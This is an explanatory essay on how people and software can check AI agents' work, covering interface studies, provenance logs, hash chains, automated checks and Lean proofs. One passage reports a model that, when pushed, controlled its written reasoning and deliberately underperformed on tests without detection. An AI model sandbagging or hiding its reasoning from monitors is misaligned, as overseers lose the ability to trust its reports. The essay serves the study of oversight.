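Two very different interfaces can present the same briefing from the same agent. A screen that shows "2.4 per 100" beside "8 per 1,000" would be simple to build, but designers usually try to spare users such detail.

In the first, the analyst works with the agent in a conversation. She asks for trials of the new medicine and gets a list, with a note that the agent could not open one recent trial. She finds that trial herself and uploads it. The agent asks whether "serious bleeding" should cover only bleeding that led to a hospital stay, and she says yes. It puts the rates into a table and waits for her reply. She notices that one rate is per 100 patient-years and the other per 1,000, and tells the agent to convert the first rate before it calculates anything. The work takes her about an hour.

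The second interface has only a box for the medicine's name and a button marked "Create briefing". Five minutes after she clicks the button, a two-page briefing with footnotes appears. The agent has taken the same eight steps and met the same problems, but it has resolved them without her.

| What happened during the work | In the conversation | In the one-button product |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: "serious bleeding" has two common definitions | The analyst chooses one | The agent chooses one, and the briefing doesn't define the phrase |
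| Failed search: the agent could not open a recent trial | The analyst supplies it | The briefing leaves it out |
| Rejected alternative: another study of the older medicine gives 12 cases per 1,000, not 8 | The analyst sees both and can ask about the choice | Only the 8 appears, with a citation |
| Pause: the rates are ready for the calculation | The analyst reads the table before she replies | The calculation starts at once |

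Omissions like these are harder to find than wrong figures. A reader who doubts a number can look it up, but she has no reason to look for a trial missing from the briefing. The log may still contain the first three items in the table, but the pause happens only during the work, so she cannot recover it from any record.

### Seams

Computer scientists were debating seamless interfaces long before AI agents existed. Mark Weiser, known for the idea of ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday surroundings), wanted tools that people could use without thinking about them. A car, for example, may have 20 or 30 electric motors that the driver never thinks about. According to Chalmers and MacColl's *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, companies and research funders turned this idea into a demand for "seamless" systems. Weiser thought seamlessness was a misleading goal.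 He preferred systems with "beautiful seams", in which different tools work together without losing what makes each one useful.

*Seamful design* means deliberately showing people some of the places where the parts of a system meet or fail to fit, so that they can act on what they see. For example, a mobile phone shows signal bars, so someone with one bar can walk to the window. The phone normally hides when it switches from one mast to another, because most people have no use for that information. People also use seams in ways their designers never planned. Chalmers, MacColl and Bell point out in *Seamful Design* that patchy coverage gives callers a believable excuse to hang up, even when the signal is strong.

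Chalmers and MacColl had made the opposite mistake in their own system, which let a visitor walking round a Glasgow exhibition share the visit with people online. A map showed everyone's position as an exact point, but the sensors tracking the walking visitor were often wrong by half a metre and occasionally by almost two. Her marker jumped about, and the others sometimes couldn't tell what she was looking at. The designers decided that they had been "excessively seamless" and that showing a blurred area might have been more useful. Giving a single bleeding rate when the two studies behind it disagree is misleadingly exact in the same way.

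Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Seamful XAI*, applied the idea to AI systems. They use "seam" to mean a mismatch between what the designers assumed and what happens when people use the system. In their example, an AI system rejects a good customer's loan application because he has four active loans. Its rules date from 2020, when the limit was three, but a change in regulation has since raised it to five. The system's explanation looks sensible to the loan officer. If she knew that the rules were out of date, she could send the application for manual review. Ehsan and colleagues developed the approach through a design exercise with 43 practitioners and users, so their work shows how a team might identify such seams, but not how many more wrong refusals a loan officer would catch.

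### The case for hiding the steps

Reviewing 500 conversations a month at an hour each would take 500 hours, much of it spent on steps that were fine. Readers don't need to see every web page that failed to load on the first attempt. *PatchLens* (2026), which draws on work by Inman and Ribes, points out that no system reveals everything, so designers always have to decide which boundaries to reveal and which to leave hidden. Chalmers and MacColl also said that seamlessness isn't always bad.

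An effortless interface may discourage thought. One of Ehsan and colleagues' informants heard a finance executive boast that his product was "so easy to use that you won't even have to think about it". *Sensible AI* (2022) argues that such interfaces encourage people to use a system's output automatically, and suggests interrupting them with something informative. For example, an interface that shows a doctor a predicted diagnosis might also show cases of similar patients who turned out to have something else.

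But people avoid interruptions they dislike. Many Claude Code users already bypass its approval prompts, and they might bypass a demanding display too. Suppose a new display raises the detection rate from 50% to 70% for checkers who use it, but a third of checkers find it so tiresome that they switch it off and catch only 20% of errors. The average detection rate then rises only to about 53%. Designers therefore need to know both how many errors people find with a display and whether they will keep using it. Researchers have begun to study how many errors people find.

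### What people miss in an ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) have looked most closely at how displays affect the way people check agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, they report three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that some of them helped build. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

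The first study used the agent's normal interface, which shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots. Users can edit the plan, watch the browser live or take control of it. Each participant ran three tasks at once, since people who use agents often want to do something else while they wait.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
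| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium task went wrong in much the same ways as the one-button briefing. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Prices also depended on residency, and the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Only two participants noticed, one after the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

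Chalmers and MacColl list several ways to present uncertain information, and three would apply to the missing youth price. An "optimistic" display shows everything as if it were correct, a "pessimistic" one shows only what is known to be correct, and a "cautious" one marks the uncertainty. An agent that includes its own estimate in a sum without a prominent warning is using an optimistic display.

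The figure of 10 in 12 describes what people and the agent produced together, and is not a detection rate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not report how many errors participants caught and repaired along the way. Some participants also noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. More detail would not necessarily have helped, because the information was often already there. Summarising the trace might help, and the second study tried three ways of doing that.

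### Flowchart, citations or a list of requirements?

In the second study, participants imagined that they had come back to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was right. Each person used three displays, with the full trace always available beside them:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display gave the answer with a short written justification, in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots.
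- The specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Below that, it listed the assumptions that had affected the answer.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
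| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The specification display did best, but the evidence for it is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, so six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own tasks, and the specification display may have had the easier ones. On some tasks, "too little information to decide" was a correct answer, and the lead author chose those tasks after the sessions had shown that this answer could be valid. Eight of the 12 participants had already used Magentic-UI in the first study.

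The extra time is also a drawback, although it includes time spent thinking aloud. People went back to the full trace eight times with the specification display, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with citations, because they found it hard to connect the list with what the agent had done. One person called the context "very torn apart".

The participants' comments are more persuasive than the percentages. Several praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Another valued the specification display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two displays made the result look more reliable than it was. The one-button briefing leaves out such information, including the assumptions and what the agent couldn't find.

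In this study the flowchart did poorly against two other summaries, while Wu and colleagues' participants did better with a graph of the agent's steps than with a chat window. The results may not conflict, because the displays were compared with different alternatives. Wu and colleagues' graph also helped much less with errors inside a correctly placed step, such as the unit slip.

### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

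For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a single interface around the specification display. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm it, or a red cross if the agent had found evidence against it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one, and two answers in each set were wrong. The researchers rotated the tasks between the two interfaces, which removed the main weakness of the second study.

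| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People using the new display rejected wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few participants, the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

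The small rise in accuracy probably did not come from finding more errors. With 48 judgements per display, 73% is 35 correct and 77% is 37. The published averages and standard deviations imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or about 54%, with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of these with the old display and none with the new one.

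The change in confidence matters more. With the old display, people were noticeably less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones. A manager could have used that difference, for example by having someone else check any answer accepted with low confidence. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers.

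These results don't prove that the new display can't improve detection. A study would need around 140 wrong answers per display to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%, and this one had 24. Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would make the results similar for any two displays. People with less time might depend on the display much more.

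The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. A product would need software to do this, and the software would make mistakes. The result therefore applies to a carefully prepared display and experienced users of one agent.

### Why a reasonable process is so convincing

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Judging an answer by the agent's plan is a good way to catch wrong answers when the plan is foolish, but it is weak grounds for accepting an answer, because agents often make mistakes while carrying out sensible plans.

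Suppose that 15% of briefings contain an error, as in the earlier calculation, and that the list of steps looks reasonable for 98% of the sound briefings and 90% of the faulty ones. A reader who sees a reasonable list should then lower her estimate of the chance of an error only from 15% to 14%. If she feels reassured and stops checking, the display has made her less careful while giving her almost no information.

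Summaries make this worse because they leave out the details that show whether the work is correct. "Extracted bleeding rates, converted to common units, compared the two medicines" describes the right briefing and the wrong one equally well, because they differ in the numbers, which the summary omits. But participants also struggled when a display showed too little of the process, because they could no longer tell where a piece of evidence belonged.

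The presence of evidence can also reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display offered support for "all the criteria that I can think of". In the third study, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. They may have chosen those checks because they are quick and give a clear result. Someone who checks the briefing's division will confirm only that 2.4 divided by 8 is 0.3.

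The green ticks may have added to the problem. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met. A reader could easily take the tick to mean that somebody had checked. Making a record easier to read doesn't make it true, and it can make a false record more convincing.

### Editing the plan together

If people are bad at judging a finished process, involving them earlier might help. In joint planning, the user and the agent agree on the steps before any of them runs. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so people seem willing to engage with a plan.

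Planning jointly with an agent can improve the work without making people better at judging it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people and agents together did better than agents alone, including studies of Magentic-UI and of Cocoa, a system in which the user and the agent share both the planning and the work. They also cite a 2025 study by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately, meaning to accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

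In the aquarium task, participants could edit the plan, and several people in the study added their own preferences at that stage, but 10 of the 12 results were still wrong. "Find the ticket prices" is a sensible step, but nobody can tell from the plan that the youth price will be missing, because the agent has to make that choice while carrying out the plan.

Letting people edit assumptions as well as steps may therefore be more useful. In its review of earlier research, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were better able to check and steer an AI data analysis when the system divided it into subgoals and assumptions that they could change. Participants in the aquarium study similarly asked to go back to a faulty step, correct it and let the agent continue from there. The analyst could then correct the 2.4 at step five without repeating the search.

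### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can continue. In one version, they commit to their own judgement before they see the AI system's answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, in tasks that involve one decision at a time, this kind of forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

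For the briefing, the product could ask the analyst roughly what bleeding rate she expects before it shows her the result. If she writes "about 20 per 1,000" and the screen then shows 2.4, she has a reason to investigate. A newcomer would not know what to write, so the method depends on the knowledge that already makes her a good checker. None of the studies described here tested it on work with many steps.

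The nearest recent experiment tested a different kind of forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review five AI-written plans, each with a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a seeded error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants saw the plan and the draft, rated how ready they were to use, and then met one of four screens:

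- One asked what the AI system might have assumed in a particular step.
- Another asked which step was the most critical, and what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group answered both questions in turn.
- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so it is unclear whether asking either question is better than asking none.

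When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was linked to less accurate feedback than no question, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half as high. The adjusted model puts all four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw figures. It also reverses the tasks, so that people appear more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones. One possible explanation is that the model counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the assumptions question worked considerably better than the raw comparison suggests. Until someone settles this, the experiment can't support a firm claim in either direction.

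The questions did change where people looked. In separate interviews with 12 other participants, five began with the draft and paid less attention to the plan, but the questions prompted people to return to steps they had skipped and to the source material. One participant realised that the plan assumed access to information that the source document did not contain. Another found the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", a common complaint about forcing. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

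The experiment could not show whether any of these questions help people find the 2.4 error in the medical briefing, because every draft in the experiment followed its plan, whereas the briefing's plan is sound and the error arose in carrying it out. A question about step five, such as "What unit does the trial use?", might still help someone find the error, but the designer would have to know in advance to ask about units.

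### Links from claims to sources

A link from each claim to its source requires less of the reader than a forcing question, because she can ignore it. In the second Grunde-McLaughlin study, people found wrong answers fastest with the citation display, and its results on wrong answers fell between those of the other two displays, although the tasks differed. In the third study, most people ignored the short summary in this style but liked being able to open the original web page.

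Links are likely to help when they make checking easier than redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. A link to the first page of a 14-page trial report hardly meets it, since the reader still has to find the right table. A link that opens the table with the figure and its column heading highlighted lets the reader check the figure in a few seconds. The reader needs to see the heading because 2.4 does appear in the trial, so the number alone wouldn't show whether it came from the wrong column.

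The briefing says that bleeding was "about 70% less common", a figure that appears in neither study. To check it, a reader needs links to the two rates, the conversion and the division, as well as to the trial. In a related result mentioned in *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of a solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution.

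Even a perfect set of links covers only what the briefing states. The trial that the agent could not open has no link because no sentence in the briefing depends on it. One participant complained that citations make the reader follow the agent's own path, so that "we cannot validate by other sources".

### Which principles have support?

The best-supported principle is that designers should not count on a readable list of steps to get people to find errors. In the first study, people missed errors even with a full trace and screenshots. In the second, many people said they accepted a wrong answer because the sequence of steps seemed sensible, which is a further reason to be careful with summaries.

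Moderate evidence supports making each check take less effort than redoing the work, though most of it comes from tasks simpler than an agent's. An overview that links each item to its evidence probably also saves time. For the briefing, the overview would be a short list of the figures behind the main claim, and each figure would open beside its unit and the trial's own table.

Designers also have good reason to test a display on wrong answers and to measure more than whether people like it. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people rated the two questions together as more helpful than either question alone, but asking both did not significantly reduce overreliance. A useful test would record the detection rate, false alarms, time taken and how confident people were in the errors they missed. Without the confidence measure, the new display in the third study would have seemed modestly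 successful.

Listing assumptions and failed searches could plausibly help people find errors, and participants asked for it, but the only balanced comparison found no increase in the number of errors caught. The case for it rests mainly on the reasoning that readers can't question a choice they don't know the agent made. There is better evidence for asking people for their own judgement before they see the answer, but only in single decisions, and it hasn't been tested in long workflows. The same is true of a compulsory pause at steps where errors are common, such as the unit conversion. Faas and colleagues drew up twelve considerations for designing oversight screens from workshops with people who had checked AI-marked tests, but they have not compared a screen that follows these considerations with one that doesn't.

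All of these experiments were also short. Sessions lasted about an hour in Ghosh and colleagues' work and in each of the three Magentic-UI studies, so they can't show whether people would still open the links or read the assumptions after 200 briefings. The analyst might read the list carefully in her first week but look only for a row of green ticks by the third month.

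## What records make automated steps checkable without a human reader?

A script that compares "per 100" with "per 1,000" works as well in the third month as in the first. But it can only compare units that someone has saved in a form a program can read, and the saved units have to match those in the trial. An organisation that wants automatic checking therefore has to decide what to record before the agent starts work.

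### What a log, a summary and written reasoning can prove

An agent's work can leave three kinds of record: the log kept by the software, the agent's own summary of what it did, and its written reasoning. Written reasoning, often called the *chain of thought*, is text that a model generates on its way to an answer or an action. For the unit conversion in the medical briefing, they might look like this:

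| Record | What it might contain | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Log | "2.4 per 100 patient-years" in the text sent to the model, and "2.4 per 1,000" in the text that came back | These texts passed between the software and the model at a given time |
| Summary | "Converted all rates to a common unit" | The agent wrote this sentence |
| Written reasoning | "The briefing uses rates per 1,000, so both figures should be in that form" | The model generated this text before its answer |

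The log is the best evidence, provided the agent can't edit it, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. This makes a step easier to check when the agent gives it to a tool. If the model converts a figure itself, the log shows only the number that went in and the number that came out. When the agent calls a conversion script, the log also holds the exact values it gave the script, and anyone can run the script again.

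A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record for these checks because it doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a model had used the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now old. In another 2025 paper, researchers including several from OpenAI called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo.

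The newest models may be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

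Those findings come largely from tests that told the model to hide something. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. An agent preparing a briefing normally has no instruction to hide anything, so its reasoning may well help an investigator see how it misread a table. But if the agent overlooks a denominator, the denominator probably won't appear in its reasoning.

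An organisation may also lose this kind of evidence when its supplier changes the model. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would copy and extend a design used in Astra until people could no longer understand models' reasoning at all. Each step's inputs and outputs would still be available.

### A record for the unit conversion

A usable record of step five needs eight fields:

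| Field | Entry for step five | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.4 serious bleeds per 100 patient-years, from step four | Software |
| Source version | The saved copy of the trial report, with the page, table and column heading | Software |
| Tool call | None; the model converted the figure itself | Software |
| Output | 2.4 serious bleeds per 1,000 patient-years | Software |
| Assumption | "Serious" means that the patient went to hospital | Agent |
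| Model version | The exact version that answered, with the date | Software |
| Authority | May convert units; may not change a source figure | Organisation |
| Approval | None required | Software |

The input and output are enough to expose the error. A script can compare them and flag the mismatch between 2.4 per 100 and 2.4 per 1,000 without knowing anything about bleeding disorders.

The source version matters because documents change. Deloitte's report on the Australian welfare system has existed in at least three versions, so a record that names only "the Deloitte report" doesn't identify which one the agent read. When someone finds a fault in a briefing, they can use the model version to find other briefings that came from the same model.

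The assumption field is the least reliable because the software can't observe assumptions, so the agent has to report them and may leave out the one that matters. The organisation can reduce this risk by asking fixed questions at each step, such as "Which definition of serious bleeding does each study use?" A blank answer then stops the work, and although a wrong answer doesn't, an auditor can check it against the source.

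### Linking the steps

To find where "about 70% less common" came from, a program has to follow links from one record to the next. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a model for such links called PROV, short for provenance.

PROV classifies what it describes as entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as the trial report or the figure 2.4. An *activity* is something that uses or produces entities, such as the conversion. An *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software with responsibility for an activity, so both the AI system and the analyst it works for are agents.

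In the briefing, the conversion *used* the extracted rate and *generated* the converted rate. The ratio of 0.3 derives from the converted rate, and the sentence about bleeding derives from the ratio. A program can trace that sentence back to the trial report by following four links.

Following the links forwards may be even more useful. If someone discovers the slip in one briefing, a program can list every other briefing that used the same converted rate. Without the links, somebody would have to search hundreds of documents for a number that might appear only as part of a percentage. But PROV describes only where a figure came from, so it would link the wrong 2.4 to the trial in the same way as the correct 24.

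Many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, for their log entries. Its conventions for AI calls give common names to details such as the model requested, the model that answered, the tool called and the amount of text processed, so one checking program can read logs from different suppliers' agents. Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional, because that text can be long and sensitive. An organisation could therefore follow the conventions and log every call, but still have no copy of the figure before or after the conversion.

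People may also change a log after something goes wrong. A *hash function* makes this easier to detect. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different string. The software can calculate a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Suppose that after a complaint someone changes the output of step five from 2.4 to 24. The fifth hash no longer matches its entry. If they recalculate that hash, the sixth no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

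Someone who controls the whole log could alter it and recalculate every hash. To guard against this, the organisation can send the latest hash to an outside party each day. The outside party learns nothing about the briefings, but can later show that the log has changed. A hash can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

### A record of the whole workflow

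Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, propose a much broader record that covers a whole workflow. It lists what the agent may do, where people review or override it, what happens when it fails, and which significant errors and unapproved actions have occurred. It also reports the total effort, including checking and repair, and the effects on people's skills, learning and job satisfaction.

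For the briefings, a workflow record might show that the agent converts units without review, that the organisation found three unit errors last quarter, and that staff spent 120 hours checking. It wouldn't contain the 2.4, so nobody could use it to correct a particular briefing. But the step records wouldn't show whether checking had used up the time saved on writing, or whether new analysts were still learning what a plausible bleeding rate looks like. An organisation needs both kinds of record, and could calculate parts of the workflow record, such as the number of failed steps, from the step records.

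The proposal came out of a workshop, and the paper reports no trial of it. Its point that audit trails depend on reviewers still being able to use them applies to every record described here. An organisation might keep perfect records but employ nobody who could interpret them.

To be useful, a record needs something to be compared with. In one example, an AI system that interviews people for a survey can reword questions and choose follow-ups, so researchers keep the path of each interview and compare it with the questionnaire that an ethics board approved. Without the approved version, they would have a complete record of what the system asked but couldn't tell whether it should have asked it. Automatic checks on the briefing also work by comparison.

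### Four mechanical checks on the briefing

| Check | What it compares | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match quotations | Each quotation and quoted figure with the saved source | Invented or altered quotations, and sources that nobody can find | A real quotation used misleadingly; the 2.4, which is in the trial |
| Recompute figures | Each result with a fresh calculation from the recorded inputs | Faulty arithmetic | A wrong input or formula; 2.4 divided by 8 really is 0.3 |
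| Test units | The input and output of each conversion, with their units | The missing factor of ten | A unit that the agent copied wrongly at step four |
| Reconcile totals | Figures that should agree with each other | A rate that doesn't fit the trial's own counts; a study that disappears between steps | An error that affects both figures; a study the search never found |

A script that compares quotations strictly raises many false alarms because of line breaks, hyphens and different kinds of quotation mark, so it has to remove these differences first. It would have caught the non-existent court cases in the *Lacey* brief, provided that it searched a trustworthy database of cases and not the open web, where an invented source can look real, as in the EY case.

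Recalculation would have caught the wrong total in Deloitte's Western Australian report, but not the steroid calculation that used the factor for the wrong drug, because its arithmetic was correct.

A script that checks units must compare their scale as well as the kind of quantity they measure. Many programs check only the kind, which stops someone adding metres to seconds. Rates per 100 patient-years and per 1,000 patient-years are the same kind of quantity, so such a check would pass the 2.4.

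Whether the unit test catches an error depends on where the unit came from. If the agent wrote "per 1,000" beside the 2.4 at step four, the input and output agree and the error gets through. It is safer to have a separate program copy the column heading from the trial's table. That program may have trouble with a badly scanned page, but it is unlikely to make the agent's mistake.

Reconciling totals can catch the error even if the unit is wrong. Suppose the trial also reports 60 serious bleeds over 2,500 patient-years. That is 24 per 1,000 patient-years, which doesn't match the 2.4 in the briefing. The same kind of check can find the trial that the agent failed to open. If the search returned 42 studies and the record shows 30 rejected and 11 used, one is missing.

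These checks are attractive because they cover every briefing. In the earlier example, 500 briefings a month contained 80 faulty steps, and 40 hours of human reading caught about five of them. Mechanical checks would match that by catching 6% of the faults. If they caught 40%, about 48 faults would get through, or about 45 if people also did the 40 hours of reading, assuming that the readers and the checks miss faults independently.

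The 40% is invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own figure with seeded errors. It should also count false alarms. With 4,000 steps a month, false alarms on 1% of sound steps would mean about 39 investigations, or a little over three hours' work at five minutes each. At 10%, the investigations would take nearly 33 hours, and people would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking.

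### Formal proof

In mathematics, software can check every step of an argument. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* tests each inference against fixed rules.

Someone who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof, but she still needs to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. She also needs to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and has no gaps, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. A program can check for both the added assumptions and the gaps.

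A human still needs to read the theorem's statement because Lean will accept a theorem that is true but useless. For example, it would accept a proof that every whole number greater than five and less than three is prime, which is true only because there are no such numbers. A mistake in a long definition can make a serious theorem empty in the same way, and it is much harder to spot.

OpenAI tested this approach on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts are divided into 372 families of related results. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement of this result takes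 nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematics library. A specialist can check those nine lines far sooner than she could read the 199 pages.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the release's main results had a Lean version, so most had no such check. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain problems and promised to fix them quickly.

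OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error spread much as the 2.4 does through the briefing. OpenAI could withdraw the dependent papers together because it knew which ones relied on the construction. It also revised 14 others.

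OpenAI's earlier release, in August, was checked more completely. It contained ten results, each with a formal proof that a machine could check again, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI had helped to write the Lean proofs, and it accepts responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. By October it had published far more results, but fewer than half of the main ones had been checked in Lean. That share may rise, since OpenAI says it will add more Lean versions as it obtains them.

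Mathematicians can't easily check the unverified manuscripts by reading them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

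### When the checked proof is not the written one

Lean checks the version written in Lean, which may differ from the paper that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example. They gave a chatbot a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1.

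When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted this proof, but the original written proof was still wrong. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have believed the original argument was sound.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function (roughly, how its rate of change changes), while the matching estimate in Lean needs five. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different argument.

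Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem can be true even if a step in the paper is false. A false step would still matter to mathematicians who want to reuse it in their own work.

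The medical briefing could fail in the same way. A script might calculate the correct figure, three times as much bleeding, and save it in the record while the text still reads "about 70% less common". The organisation can prevent this by having software insert each figure from the checked record, so that the agent never retypes it. The agent would still choose the words around the figure, so wording that plays down the risk, such as "only three times as common", would pass every numerical check.

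### Work without exact rules

In the briefing's eight steps, conversion, calculation and most of the citation work have rules exact enough for a program to test, but setting the question, selecting the studies and deciding what to emphasise do not.

An organisation can turn part of that judgement into rules. For example, it might have a script reject any study that isn't recorded as a randomised trial that followed adults for at least six months. But somebody has to decide that six months is long enough. The rule could also do harm in an unusual case, such as by rejecting the only trial in patients with kidney disease because it lasted five months.

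A correct calculation may still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the agent converts the rate correctly and reports 24 serious bleeds per 1,000 patient-years for the new medicine and 8 for the older one. The quotations match, the units agree and the ratio is three. But if the new medicine's trial enrolled much older patients, who bleed more easily, their age may explain some or all of the difference. A briefing that attributed the difference to the medicine would still pass all four mechanical checks.

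Formal proof has the same limit. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because ordinary mathematical language is too ambiguous. Their argument concerns the hardest possible cases, so a program might still translate most papers well. But a question such as "Is this medicine safe?" leaves far more open to interpretation than a theorem does.

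The other limit is that a complete record of what an agent did may not show that the agent skipped a necessary step. If the agent never searched the register of unpublished trials, the log has no entry for that search, and all its other entries may be correct. Hashes don't reveal the omission, because nobody removed an entry from the log.

The organisation can catch some omissions by listing the required searches in advance. A script can then compare the list with the log and report any that the agent did not run. This check covers only the searches that somebody thought to require, so a specialist should review the list from time to time.

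Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar complaint about OpenAI's release, saying that the company should also publish the problems its model had failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI gave statistics on how many problems it had attempted, but outsiders cannot judge where the model is weak without knowing which ones it failed to solve.

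### Storage, privacy and monitoring of staff

Storage is cheap for a workflow like this one. If each of the 4,000 monthly step records takes 50 kilobytes, they total 200 megabytes. Saved copies of 20 trial reports per briefing, at two megabytes each, would add 20 gigabytes if no two briefings shared a source. At typical cloud prices of a few cents per gigabyte per month, storing one month's records would cost less than a dollar a month. Screenshots and video need far more space. The larger expense is probably the engineers' time to build the record and keep it working when suppliers change their products.

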